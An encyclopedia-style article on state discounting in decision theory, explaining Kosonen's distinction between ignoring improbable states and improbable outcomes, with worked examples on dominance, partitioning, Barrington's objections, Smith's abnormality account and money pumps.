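# State discounting: ignoring low-probability states of the world

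## What does it mean to ignore improbable states rather than improbable outcomes?

State discounting is a view in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. On this view, a chooser should ignore every possible state of the world whose probability falls below some threshold and compare the options on the states that remain. Petra Kosonen named the view in her Oxford thesis, *Tiny probabilities of vast value* (2022). It is a form of probability discounting, on which tiny probabilities count as zero when choosing. State discounters ignore improbable states, while others ignore improbable outcomes, and the two policies can lead to different choices between the same two options. Kosonen's interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* points out that ignoring states is the version that fits a familiar argument against working on existential risks, which is that one person's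 chance of making the difference is too small to count.

### Expected utility and Pascal's Mugging

A prospect is an option with uncertain results. A state is a way the world might be that the chooser does not control and that determines what each option yields. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the states are rain and no rain. An outcome is what the chooser ends up with, given an option and a state, such as staying dry but having to carry an umbrella. Exactly one state obtains, and the probabilities of the states must not depend on the choice. Here they don't, because carrying an umbrella does not change the odds of rain.

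Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is. To get the expected utility of a prospect X, multiply the utility of its outcome in each state by the probability of that state, and add up the results:

EU(X) = Σ p(s) · u(X, s), summing over all states s.

Orthodox decision theory requires choosing the prospect with the highest expected utility. In an example from Kosonen's essay *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Charity A saves one person for certain and Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. B saves ten people in expectation, so the theory favours B. By the same arithmetic, it also favours Charity Z over Charity A, because Z has a 10⁻²⁶ probability of saving 10²⁷ people, which is again ten in expectation.

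Pascal's Mugging, which Nick Bostrom published in 2009 after informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, illustrates this with a story. A stranger tells Pascal that he is an Operator from the Seventh Dimension and will use magic to give him an extra thousand quadrillion happy days there in exchange for ten livres. Pascal is nearly sure that the man is lying. If he puts the chance that the offer is genuine at one in a quadrillion (an illustrative figure chosen here), the expected gain is still a thousand happy days, which is worth far more to him than ten livres. If Pascal is more sceptical, the mugger can raise the offer. As long as utility has no upper limit and Pascal gives some probability above zero to the mugger's being able to deliver any finite reward, some offer will be large enough to make paying worthwhile in expectation.

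Philosophers call the willingness to accept the mugger's offer "fanaticism". In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) describes the fanatic as holding that one should accept any finite loss for a tiny probability of a large enough gain. Tarsney defends a middle view, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes. One can avoid fanaticism by holding that utility has a ceiling, or that a chooser should first rule out whatever she knows to be false. Probability discounting is the bluntest alternative. It lets Pascal treat the chance that the mugger is honest as zero and keep his money.

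### From Bernoulli's coin to Monton's threshold

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the idea to solve a puzzle he had devised, now known as the St. Petersburg game. In the modern version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. The probability of needing exactly n flips is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected payment. Because the game has no maximum length, the expected payment is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bernoulli's solution, which Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting* dates to 1714, was to ignore the very improbable cases.

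Proposed thresholds for neglecting a probability vary widely. Buffon set his at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that possibility. Condorcet similarly chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. Bradley Monton, writing in 2019, was willing to neglect a run of fifty tails with a fair coin, which gives a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Buffon's threshold is some 200 billion times as high as Monton's, yet the St. Petersburg game is worth about $13 on Buffon's threshold and about $50 on Monton's. The choice of threshold matters much more for real dangers. Buffon and Condorcet would both neglect a risk of one in a million, which is far above Monton's threshold.

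Monton accepts that there is no single correct threshold and leaves each person to choose one, within reason. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* sets out standard objections to such thresholds, including that any particular one is arbitrary and that there is no good reason for the principles of rational behaviour to change abruptly at a cut-off.

The modern defenders also disagree about whether rationality requires discounting. Nicholas J. J. Smith argued in 2014 that rationality permits but does not require discounting small probabilities to zero, and he allowed the threshold to vary between situations. Monton argued that rationality does require it. His formulation, as quoted in Pruss (2022), *How to discount small probabilities*, concerns "possibilities that have very small probabilities of occurring". Such a possibility could be a result, like winning a million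 dollars, or a circumstance, like the drawing of a particular number.

### Ignoring improbable outcomes

Outcome discounting first groups an option's possible outcomes by utility, so that equally good results count as one outcome and their probabilities add together. It then removes negligible outcomes, which are those whose total probability is below the discounting threshold. Next, it conditionalizes on none of the removed outcomes happening, dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they again add up to one. The option's score is the expected utility of what is left, and options with higher scores rank higher. Kosonen calls this Naive Discounting.

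Ignoring improbable outcomes deals with Pascal's mugger easily enough, but it has an awkward consequence for a free lottery ticket. Suppose the ticket pays $1,000,000 with negligible probability and nothing otherwise. If we ignore the million, the ticket is worth zero, the same as no ticket. But the ticket cannot leave its holder worse off and might make her rich. Treating the two as equal violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every state and better in some possible state. The principle is hard to give up because we compare prospects to get better outcomes, and the ticket is certain to do at least as well as no ticket.

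The obvious fix is to rank options that tie after discounting by their undiscounted expected utility. Discounting with this tie-break, which Kosonen calls Lexical Discounting, ranks the free ticket above no ticket. The tie-break does not help in the following case from Kosonen's thesis, which has four states, a threshold of 0.03 and utilities equal to dollars.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
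| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B dominates A because it pays $90 more in state 2 and the same in every other state. A yields $100 with probability 0.01, which is negligible, so discounting ignores that outcome. The remaining probability is 0.99, including a 0.5 chance of $10, so A scores 0.5/0.99 × 10, or about 5.05. B yields $100 with probability 0.02, which is also negligible. The remaining probability is 0.98, including a 0.49 chance of $10, so B scores exactly 5. A therefore ranks above B, and the tie-break does not apply because the scores differ.

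The chooser's mistake is to ignore different states for the two options. She keeps state 2 when scoring A, because A pays $10 there and that outcome is probable enough to count. She discards state 2 when scoring B, because B's $100 outcome is too improbable. Raising the payment in state 2 from $10 to $100 therefore lowers the score, even though it improves the option.

A threshold of 0.03 is absurdly high and serves only to keep the numbers readable. Suppose instead that the two small states each have probability ε, with 2ε below any chosen threshold, and the two large states share the rest equally. B still scores 5, and A scores 5/(1 − ε), which is always more than 5. With Monton's threshold, A would still win, but by a smaller margin.

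### Ignoring improbable states

State discounting removes the mismatch by striking out circumstances. The chooser finds the states whose probability is below the threshold, supposes that none of them obtains, and works out each option's expected utility on the states that are left. Write EU*(X) for that figure. Then X is at least as good as Y if and only if

- EU*(X) is greater than EU*(Y), or
- EU*(X) equals EU*(Y), and EU(X) is at least as great as EU(Y).

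The second clause is the same tie-break as before. In the four-state gamble, states 2 and 3 each have a probability below 0.03, so state discounting ignores both when evaluating A and B. That leaves each option with an even chance of $10 or nothing, and an expected utility of 5. The tie-break then compares the undiscounted expected utilities, 6 for A and 6.9 for B, and correctly favors B.

The repair also works in other cases. If a chooser ignores the same states for both options, an option that is at least as good in every state must score at least as well on the remaining states. If the scores tie, that option is better in some ignored state of non-zero probability, so it has the higher undiscounted expected utility. This argument requires the chooser to ignore the same states for both options, and one of the three versions of the view that Kosonen distinguishes does not meet that condition.

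The tie-break also makes "ignoring" a slightly misleading word, because negligible states still count when everything else is equal. If the mugger asked for nothing, accepting and declining would tie on the remaining states, and the tie-break would favour accepting. If he asked for even one livre, declining would be favoured, whatever he promised. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects to this sort of insensitivity, arguing that people who exclude a state will not take any bet on it, and will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, or between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same risk. The tie-break answers the charge of indifference when the options are otherwise equal, but it doesn't help when the safer option is even slightly worse in the remaining states.

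State discounting does more than fix a flaw in outcome discounting. The two can disagree even when neither option dominates the other, as in the following example, which again uses a threshold of 0.03.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |

An outcome discounter looks at A and sees a 4% chance of 100, which is above the threshold and stays. A scores 4. With B, she drops the 2% chance of 0 and the 2% chance of 5, which leaves a certain 1. She prefers A. A state discounter drops states 1 and 2, since each has a probability of only 2%. In the state that remains A pays 0 and B pays 1, so he prefers B. (States 1 and 2 count as separate because B pays differently in them. How to divide up the possibilities is a difficulty of its own.)

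A's prize of 100 is relatively likely, but each of the two ways of getting it is unlikely. Outcome discounting adds their probabilities together, while state discounting considers each separately. This difference can also change whether Pascal pays the mugger. Suppose he already gives a 5% chance to an afterlife exactly as good as the mugger's reward. A reward of that size is then no longer a negligible outcome for him, and paying raises its probability very slightly. An outcome discounter with a 3% threshold has to count that small increase, multiplied by a thousand quadrillion days, and so pays. A state discounter still ignores the state in which the mugger delivers, however likely Pascal thinks the afterlife is.

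According to Kosonen, state discounting captures the idea that one should ignore very small changes in probability rather than very small probabilities. For example, a treatment might raise a patient's chance of recovery from 50% to 51%. None of the outcomes is improbable, so an outcome discounter with a threshold of 0.03 weighs the extra percentage point as usual. A state discounter considers three states: the patient recovers either way (0.50), recovers only with the treatment (0.01), or does not recover (0.49). With the same threshold, he ignores the second state, which is the only one in which the treatment helps. He would therefore take the treatment if it were free but would not pay anything for it.

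### Who holds the view

In her thesis, Kosonen sets out and tests the ways of discounting small probabilities, and concludes that every version of state discounting violates some plausible principle of rational choice. The relevant chapter, "How to Discount Small Probabilities", does not seem to have appeared in revised form as an article. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) argues against discounting in general, on the ground that a series of trades can exploit those who practise it.

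No one seems to have defended state discounting under that name. The nearest thing to a defence is Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* (he is not the Smith of 2014). A de minimis risk is one small enough to ignore legitimately, and Smith's theory permits people to ignore de minimis states and maximize expected utility over the others. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson objected that this allows people to choose dominated options. Suppose one option yields 1 in every state, and another yields 1 in every state except one, where it yields −1. If that state is de minimis and is ignored, the two options have equal expected utility. Martin Smith is willing to accept this result, arguing that someone who may ignore a state may also regard the two options as equivalent. But he also offers a tie-break by undiscounted expected utility, as in Kosonen's definition,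 and notes that the theory then never permits a dominated choice.

Smith's reason for ignoring states also applies to state discounting. Suppose someone is choosing between two grocery shops. The road to the first passes some diplomatic buildings, so taking it very slightly raises the chance of colliding with an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and setting off a nuclear war. Once that possibility is included in an expected utility calculation, it can outweigh the distance and the prices, which should determine the decision. Smith objects that the calculation goes wrong, and he would object even if it took no time or effort.

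Smith chooses which states to ignore differently, though. He goes by abnormality, which is how much more explanation a state would need, if it obtained, than its absence would. A state can be improbable without being abnormal. For example, building materials release radon, a radioactive gas, usually in tiny amounts. A dangerously high level in one batch could therefore be improbable enough for a state discounter to ignore. Smith would not ignore it on that basis, because averages alone do not make a high reading something that needs explaining. If the batch had passed a thorough radioactivity test, a high level would need explaining, and Smith might then allow the buyer to disregard it.

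## How finely should states be divided?

The definition of state discounting doesn't specify how finely to divide the states. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a driver deciding whether to wear a seatbelt on the way to the grocery shop. Her chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 32 billion for each inch of a five-mile drive. If she treats an accident in each inch as a separate state, she can ignore every possible accident and leave the seatbelt off. If 1 in 32 billion is still above her threshold, she can divide the drive into even smaller parts.

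A partition divides all the possibilities into mutually exclusive states. Kosonen's State Individuation Problem is that in a detailed enough partition, every state is negligible, including the safe ones. The question is whether there is a privileged partition that avoids this.

Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, describes a homeowner who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in its walls. Half of these houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, and the two are equally harmful. The homeowner ignores any possibility with a probability below 1 in 15,000. If asbestos counts as one possibility, he must consider it, and it may rule out drilling. If blue and brown asbestos count as separate possibilities, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000 and he can ignore both. Expected utility theory gives the same answer either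 way, because two 1 in 20,000 chances of the same harm add as much expected disutility as one 1 in 10,000 chance.

The calculation breaks down if the states are described in full detail. The drill will also release plaster, wood or concrete in some exact quantity and mixture, and a full description would distinguish millions of possibilities, all below the threshold. The homeowner would then have to suppose that none of them happens, which is impossible. Under the relative threshold that Lee-Stronach proposed in 2018, the chooser ignores a state only if it is much less probable than the most probable one, which avoids this problem. Smith replies that if the description is so fine that all the possibilities are about equally probable, the chooser ignores nothing. Barrington adds that splitting a safe state in two doubles the relative probability of a dangerous one, so an irrelevant detail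 can turn a permitted act into a forbidden one.

### Division by utility

Kosonen's candidate solution is to count two states as different only if at least one option has a different utility in them. The two kinds of asbestos then form one state with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the homeowner has to consider it. The exact mixture of plaster and wood no longer separates states, because he doesn't care about it. States that differ only in the inch at which the driver has an accident also merge, as long as an accident is equally bad wherever it happens.

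Even so, all the remaining states may be negligible. In a lottery with a million equally likely prizes, each of a different value, every state has a probability of one in a million. The chooser could lower her threshold until some states count, but this doesn't help when every state has a probability of zero. Kosonen's example is an idealised dart thrown at a board on which every point yields a different utility. The dart must land somewhere, but it has zero probability of hitting any given point. Any threshold above zero excludes every point, and a threshold of zero means not discounting at all. One could reply that such cases hardly ever arise in practice.

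A more common difficulty is that utilities rarely match exactly. An accident near a hospital is presumably a little less bad than one far from help, and even a slight difference in utility creates a separate state.

### The two commanders

Barrington uses a slight difference of this kind in "Ignoring the Improbable", an essay in his 2022 thesis that treats discounting in general as ignoring states. Boris and Doris are military commanders who each want to test a new missile and have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of malfunctioning and hitting a nearby building. Boris's would hit a building with 100 people in it, while Doris's would be equally likely to hit a building with 99 people or one with 101. The discounting threshold is 0.003.

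| | Missile works | Kills 99 | Kills 100 | Kills 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boris | 0.996 | – | 0.004 | – |
| Doris | 0.996 | 0.002 | – | 0.002 |

A successful test is worth 10 to either commander, and Barrington represents any killing of civilians as infinitely bad. Boris has to consider the malfunction, so he must not fire. Doris ignores both of her possible malfunctions, values the test at 10 and fires. Yet the two tests have the same chance of killing civilians and the same expected number of deaths, 0.4. With enough buildings, each holding a different number of people, even a 50% chance of killing civilians would be made up entirely of negligible states.

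Barrington points out that Boris and Doris are, strictly speaking, in different situations that each has described correctly, not in one situation described in two ways. He concludes that privileging one partition over another will not help. But dividing states by utility does help in the case as he sets it up. In his table, killing 99 people and killing 101 both have a utility of minus infinity, so Doris's two states merge into one with a probability of 0.004, and she may not fire either.

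That result depends on a utility scale that doesn't distinguish 99 deaths from 101, though even an absolutist would presumably accept that 99 is better. Suppose instead that each death has a utility of −100. The undiscounted expected utility of both tests is then about −30. Boris's score stays at −30. Doris's two states now differ in utility, so they remain separate, and ignoring them gives her a score of 10. The oddity therefore returns for anyone who thinks the number of deaths matters. Doris could treat nearly equal utilities as equal, but she would have to decide how close they must be, and two similar disasters could still fall on opposite sides of her cutoff.

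Another way to avoid the problem is to consider the probability that at least 99 civilians will die, which is 0.004 for both commanders. Rethink Priorities' tool for donors takes a related approach, ranking possible results by value and cutting off only the extremes. However, anyone who does this is no longer using state discounting.

### What gets lost with an ignored state

Barrington's other three objections would apply even if everyone agreed on the partition. The first is that a discounter cannot take account of how probable an ignored state is. For example, a clinician might ignore risks below 1 in 500,000. An ordinary dose of a vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Adding a chemical turns the dose pink and raises that chance to 1 in 1 million, which is still below the threshold. The clinician is therefore indifferent between the two doses, although the pink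 one is deadlier and has no advantage.

Kosonen's tie-break by undiscounted expected utility favours the ordinary dose, provided the patient's death is only finitely bad. If it is infinitely bad, as in Barrington's version, both doses have an expected utility of minus infinity and remain tied. The tie-break also doesn't help if the pink dose is a penny cheaper, because there is then no tie to break and, under state discounting, the clinician should inject the pink dose.

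The second objection is that a discounter is also insensitive to how bad an ignored state is. Barrington imagines a surgeon choosing between two brain implants for a patient with severe depression. There is a 0.499 chance that only the first would cure her, a 0.499 chance that only the second would, and a 0.002 chance that she would be paralysed whichever is used, in which case the second would still cure her depression and the first would not. A surgeon who ignores the possibility of paralysis is indifferent, but should clearly choose the second. Monton's proposed rule against dominated options doesn't help, because each implant is better in one of the likely states. Kosonen's tie-break resolves this case, but it would not help if the chance that only the first would cure her were 0.4995 and the chance that only the second would were 0.4985. The first would then do better across the remaining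 states, even though the second would still be more likely overall to cure her.

In another of Barrington's examples, a car has a device that will set off all the world's nuclear warheads if the driver hits someone. If the chance of hitting someone is small enough to ignore, a discounter is as willing to drive this car as an ordinary one. With the tie-break, she prefers the ordinary car unless the one with the device uses slightly less petrol.

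The third objection is that ignoring a state to get the right verdict on one act can give the wrong verdict on another. Suppose someone has promised not to play the trumpet while his housemate Leonard is at home. Leonard spends one randomly chosen night of the year there, so the chance that he is at home tonight is 1 in 365. If the trumpeter ignores states less likely than 1 in 350, he may play. A billionaire then offers him a bet that pays $1 billion if Leonard is at home and costs a penny if he isn't. The bet is worth about $2.7 million in expectation, but the trumpeter declines it because he ignores the state in which he would win. As with the mugger, the tie-break would make him accept the bet only if it were free.

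How much these cases matter depends on the threshold. With Monton's threshold, the chance of fifty tails in a row, the clinician would have to count the risks of both vaccines. The discounter would refuse only bets on events about that unlikely, which is close to what the view is meant to do. Even the nuclear car would add fewer than 0.00001 expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. A low threshold does not protect against Doris's problem in the same way, because a large risk can always be divided among more states.

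### Moving the threshold

A discounter might lower the threshold as the partition becomes finer. If Doris's threshold were half of Boris's, she would have to consider both malfunctions and could not fire. Barrington answers with a third commander, Morris, whose missile is slightly safer, with a 0.0029 chance of a malfunction. This is below the threshold of 0.003, so Morris may ignore it and fire. Now suppose that he will also win one of 400 prizes, all of different values, if the missile works. Each of the safe states has a probability of about 0.0025, so every state is below the threshold. If Morris lowers the threshold far enough to count the safe states, he must also count the malfunction, and the offer of a prize has then made the test impermissible.

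The same example is a problem for the proposal to lower the threshold whenever all the states are negligible. If Morris lowers it only until one state counts, that state will be the malfunction, which is now the most likely single state. He would then have to act as if the missile were certain to fail.

The threshold could instead vary with the options. To choose between the vaccines, the clinician could set it at 1 in 50 million, which excludes the risk of the ordinary dose but not that of the pink one, so she would rank the ordinary dose above giving no vaccine. If a blue vaccine with a risk of only 1 in a billion then becomes available, she has to lower the threshold until only the blue dose's risk is negligible to get the right result again. The ordinary dose's risk now counts too, and since killing a patient is infinitely bad, she ranks that dose below giving no vaccine, which reverses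 her ranking of those two options just because a third was added.

Giving each act its own threshold causes problems for acts that combine two others. Suppose that playing a gold trumpet means accepting the billionaire's bet and playing a silver one means declining it. If the threshold for the gold trumpet is high, the billion dollars are ignored and the bet seems only to lose a penny. If it is low, the billion dollars count, but so does the infinitely bad broken promise. This objection is much weaker if the broken promise is only finitely bad, because a billion dollars could then outweigh it.

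In *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that any acceptable threshold has to vary with context, including the number of people at risk. But a decision can be divided just as a state can. Suppose a chemical gives each person exposed to it a one-in-a-million chance of death, and 10,000 towns of 1,000 people each decide whether to allow it. Each town might reasonably call the risk negligible, yet about ten people will die if all of them allow it. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that someone would have to assess the risk for the whole population, over time, and together with other risks people will face later, which no real regulator could do.

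Hayley Clatterbuck, writing for Rethink Priorities, defends rounding down and ties the threshold to the quality of the evidence. A weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. Similarly, our evidence often cannot distinguish a very small probability from zero, and Clatterbuck thinks we may then round it down. This gives the driver a reason to keep her seatbelt on, because she knows her overall risk of an accident fairly well, and dividing the drive into inches does not make her less informed about it. Boris and Doris also know their risks precisely, so the defence gives neither of them a reason to ignore anything.

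Clatterbuck also allows a chooser to stop rounding a state down when comparing it with another, or when the stakes change. That would let the clinician reject the pink vaccine. But the threshold alone then determines little, because the chooser also has to judge whether her evidence is vague enough and whether rounding down is the more dangerous mistake. Clatterbuck accepts that some arbitrariness remains.

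### Abnormality instead of probability

Martin Smith's proposal to ignore abnormal possibilities deals with subdivision more directly. He ranks possibilities by how much explanation they would need, with 0 for the most normal. A possibility that can come about in either of two ways is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two:

ab(X or Y) = min(ab(X), ab(Y)).

This is because explaining either X or Y is enough to explain "X or Y". Probabilities add up, so a substantial probability can consist entirely of negligible ones. But if a possibility is normal enough to count, at least one of its parts must be too, however finely we divide it. If Doris's missile is equally likely to veer towards either building and neither mishap needs more explaining than the other, each is as abnormal as a malfunction in general, so she and Boris get the same verdict.

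Subdividing can still change the abnormality of what the chooser is considering. Suppose a missile could hit a near building because of an ordinary steering fault, but a far one only if three separate safety systems also failed. As a single state, "malfunction" is as normal as the steering fault, so the commander has to consider both buildings. If she divides it by building, she may be able to ignore the far one. Smith proves that further division eventually makes no difference. This happens once no state contains possibilities of different ranks, because every part of a state then has the same rank as the whole, and the chooser keeps or ignores all of it together. His approach therefore has a principled stopping point, which a probability threshold lacks.

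The rule that makes this possible also creates a problem, which Smith leaves open. After an earthquake, 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any of them fails. Engineers have tested every support, so any failure would need a special explanation. By the rule above, a collapse is no more normal than the failure of a single support, so someone thinking of moving in might be allowed to ignore it. But if each support has an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is about 33%. Smith says that a probability threshold would do no better, because one could divide the collapse into many improbable versions. If a collapse is equally bad whichever support fails, dividing states by utility prevents this, so Kosonen's solution does better here.

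Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, agree that abnormality is not additive but object that how abnormal a risk is can differ from how dangerous it is. A disease may be abnormal and still common, or have no clear early symptoms, as with some cases of Lyme disease. Smith replies that, as with radon, whether the risk may be ignored depends on the evidence, so a traveller with no symptoms may ignore Lyme disease when booking a trip, but perhaps not after finding a tick bite.

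Ignoring abnormal states also doesn't achieve everything that people wanted from a probability threshold. On Smith's account, no result of a fair lottery needs a special explanation, so he would never ignore the one marked ticket that condemns an innocent person to death, however many tickets were blank. By the same reasoning, a long run of tails doesn't seem abnormal either, in which case his theory would not limit how much someone should pay to play Bernoulli's coin game.

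It also doesn't answer Barrington's complaints about what happens after a chooser ignores a state. Smith regards a fatal accident on a short, familiar drive as abnormal enough to ignore, and someone who ignored that possibility could still choose the nuclear car to save a little petrol.

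## Does state discounting rank options consistently?

A rule that divides states by utility must specify which options' utilities to use, and Kosonen distinguishes three versions of state discounting that do this differently. Pairwise State Discounting compares options two at a time and divides the states afresh for each pair. Set-Dependent State Discounting divides the states once, using the utilities of all available options. Baseline State Discounting compares each option separately with the status quo prospect, which is the option of doing nothing. The choice matters because a state that is probable enough to count in one comparison can be divided in another into states that are each too improbable to count.

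### A circle of preferences

Kosonen's example uses a random whole number from 1 to 100 and a threshold of 0.02. Utilities again equal dollars, and a state with a probability of exactly 0.02 is not ignored.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

A pairwise discounter makes three comparisons:

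- **A and B.** Both options pay the same on 1 as on 2, so those numbers form a single state with a probability of 0.02, which counts. A is worth $20 and B is worth $10, so she prefers A.
- **B and C.** C pays more on 1 than on any other number, so 1 is a state of its own and she ignores it. On all the other numbers B pays $10 and C pays $1, so she prefers B.
- **C and A.** C pays different amounts on 1 and 2, so these are separate states and she ignores both. On the remaining numbers C pays $1 and A pays nothing, so she prefers C.

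These preferences violate acyclicity, the principle that preferences never run in a circle. If all three options are available, she has no best one, because for each option there is another she prefers. Expected utility theory ranks A first at $20, then C at $10.99, then B at $10.

Her preferences can form a circle even when one option is an improved copy of another. Let A+ be the same as A but with an extra dollar on the number 1. When she compares A+ with A, the states she doesn't ignore are tied, and the tie-break favours A+. She still prefers A to B. But A+ pays $1,001 on 1 and $1,000 on 2, so when she compares it with B she has to treat the two numbers as separate states, and she ignores both. In the remaining states B pays $10 and A+ pays nothing, so she prefers B to A+.

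A set-dependent discounter avoids the circle when A, B and C are all available. C's payments separate 1 from 2, so she ignores both numbers and chooses B, which pays the most on the other numbers. Without C, 1 and 2 merge again and she chooses A over B. A new option can reasonably change a choice if it gives information about the existing ones, but C gives no information about which number will come up. Even an unattractive option, such as an offer to fine her $1 on the number 1 and $2 on any other number, would have the same effect. An option that paid a different amount on each of the hundred numbers would make every state negligible.

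This breaks two principles of consistent choice. Contraction Consistency requires that if she may choose an option from a set, she may also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. She may choose B from all three options, but not from A and B alone. Strong Expansion Consistency requires that if she may choose A from a set that also contains B, and may choose B after the set grows, then she may still choose A. She may choose A from the pair, but only B once C is added. Kosonen notes that anyone with cyclic preferences must violate Contraction Consistency. Whatever such a person picks from the full set, she would reject it in some pair.

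### Money pumps

Circular preferences also expose a chooser to exploitation. A money pump is a series of trades in which someone pays for a thing she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which trades were coming. Suppose a pairwise discounter holds A. She willingly swaps A for C, and then C for B. Because A is worth $15 to her even after a $5 fee and B is worth $10, she then pays the fee to swap B for A, which leaves her with A again and $5 less than she started with.

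She can escape this pump by looking ahead. If she ever holds B, she will pay $5 to return to A, so swapping C for B would leave her with A minus $5. She prefers C to that, so she keeps C. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a pump that exploits people with foresight by putting the payment first. A trader offers to let her keep A for $5. If she declines, he offers to swap her A for B, and if she declines that, he offers to swap her A for C. The trading ends once she accepts an offer.

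She reasons backwards from the last offer, which she would accept because she prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus $5 and B, so she pays the $5. If she had refused all three offers, she would have kept A without paying. Adding the same sum to every payment does not change her preferences, so Gustafsson's longer version of the pump also works on her. Her losses can then exceed a million dollars.

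Whether the trader can exploit a set-dependent discounter depends on which options she counts as available. If she leaves out those she knows she won't end up with, she again sees the first offer as a choice between A minus $5 and B, and she pays. If she counts every option she could still get, including C, she treats the numbers 1 and 2 as separate states and ignores both. She then refuses to pay and takes B at the next offer. This saves her $5, but only because she lets an option she is sure to reject affect her choice.

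Isaac Levi argues in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* that money-pump arguments for acyclic preferences fail. One might also object that paying for A when it was free is worse than merely having A and $5 less, so the chooser should refuse the first offer. Gustafsson replies that if we can redescribe outcomes this freely, no sequence of choices will count as irrational. In any case, a pairwise discounter has a problem even if she never meets a trader, because she can't use her preferences to choose from A, B and C.

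### Two coins

Pairwise and Set-Dependent State Discounting respect statewise dominance, because they ignore the same states for all the options in a comparison. But they violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level.

Kosonen's example uses two unusual coins, tossed independently, and a probability threshold of 0.03. Option A's outcome depends on the first coin and option B's on the second.

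| | Heads: $10 | Tails: $0 | Edge: $100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (first coin) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| B (second coin) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

Each option has a 0.51 chance of paying at least $10, but B has twice the chance of paying $100, so B stochastically dominates A. The two coins can land in nine ways. State discounting ignores the five in which at least one coin lands on its edge, because each has a negligible probability. Counting only the other four, in which each coin shows heads or tails, A has a 50.5% chance of paying $10 and B has a 50% chance. State discounting therefore ranks A above B, with expected values of $5.05 and $5. Raising the top prize from $100 to $1 billion for both options would not change this ranking.

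The chances and prizes here are the same as in the four-state gamble, where a state discounter correctly chose B. In that gamble, B's extra chance of $100 came in a state where A paid $10, and she ignored that state for both options. With independent coins, B's extra chance of $100 comes at the expense of its chance of heads. When she ignores the edges, she ignores the extra chance of $100 but still counts the lower chance of heads.

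A state discounter might reply that the circumstances in which she wins each prize matter, as well as how likely she is to win it. But the coins are unrelated, and she doesn't care how either lands. Whatever sum she hopes to win, A gives her no better chance of winning it than B does, so it is hard to see a reason to choose A.

### Comparing each option with doing nothing

Baseline State Discounting gives each option a score that doesn't depend on the other options available, so it cannot rank options in a circle. In the random number example, if doing nothing pays $0, A scores 20, B scores 10 and C scores 1, whichever of them are on offer.

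The drawback is that a chooser may ignore different states for different options. When doing nothing has the same result in every state, only the option's own payments distinguish the states. The states are then the option's outcomes, and the view becomes outcome discounting with a tie-break. It therefore fails in the same way, ranking A above B by 5.05 to 5 in the four-state gamble even though B dominates A.

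With a threshold of 0.02, the original A scores 20, but the extra dollar in A+ lowers the score to 0. A+ pays different amounts on 1 and 2, so a baseline discounter ignores both numbers.

The two views do have different implications when the result of doing nothing is uncertain, as with the treatment that slightly raises a patient's chance of recovery. But a theory of rational choice should also work when doing nothing has a certain result.

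One reply is to discard all dominated options first and apply discounting to the rest. Kosonen calls this ad hoc, though she allows that some people may accept the extra complexity to get more intuitive verdicts. The rule also makes a baseline discounter's choices cyclic again. The discounter chooses A+ over A because A+ dominates A, A over B by 20 to 10, and B over A+ by 10 to 0.

The rule also doesn't help when one option almost dominates another. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) raises this problem for using dominance to break ties. If B paid $9.99 instead of $10 in the four-state gamble or the two-coin example, it would no longer dominate A. A would still rank higher, at 5.05 to about 5, even though B would still have twice the chance of paying $100.

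Monton replies that expected utility theory also violates statewise dominance, so such violations should not count against discounting. Suppose two options are identical except that one also pays $1 if an idealised dart hits the exact centre of a board. This has probability zero, so the options have equal expected utility even though one dominates the other. However, expected utility theory only treats these options as equal, whereas a baseline discounter strictly prefers a dominated option in a case where the difference between the options has a real chance of mattering.

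### Cutting off extreme results

Kosonen considers two other forms of discounting that handle all these dominance cases correctly. Neither ignores states. In Stochastic Discounting, the chooser starts with the smallest possible gain, u₁, and works upwards:

P(at least u₁) · u₁ + P(at least u₂) · (u₂ − u₁) + …

She stops when the next probability falls below the threshold, and she treats losses the same way. In the two-coin example, both options have a 0.51 chance of at least $10 and a negligible chance of $100, so both score 5.1 and the tie-break selects B. She counts the $100 prize as $10, whereas an outcome discounter would ignore it entirely.

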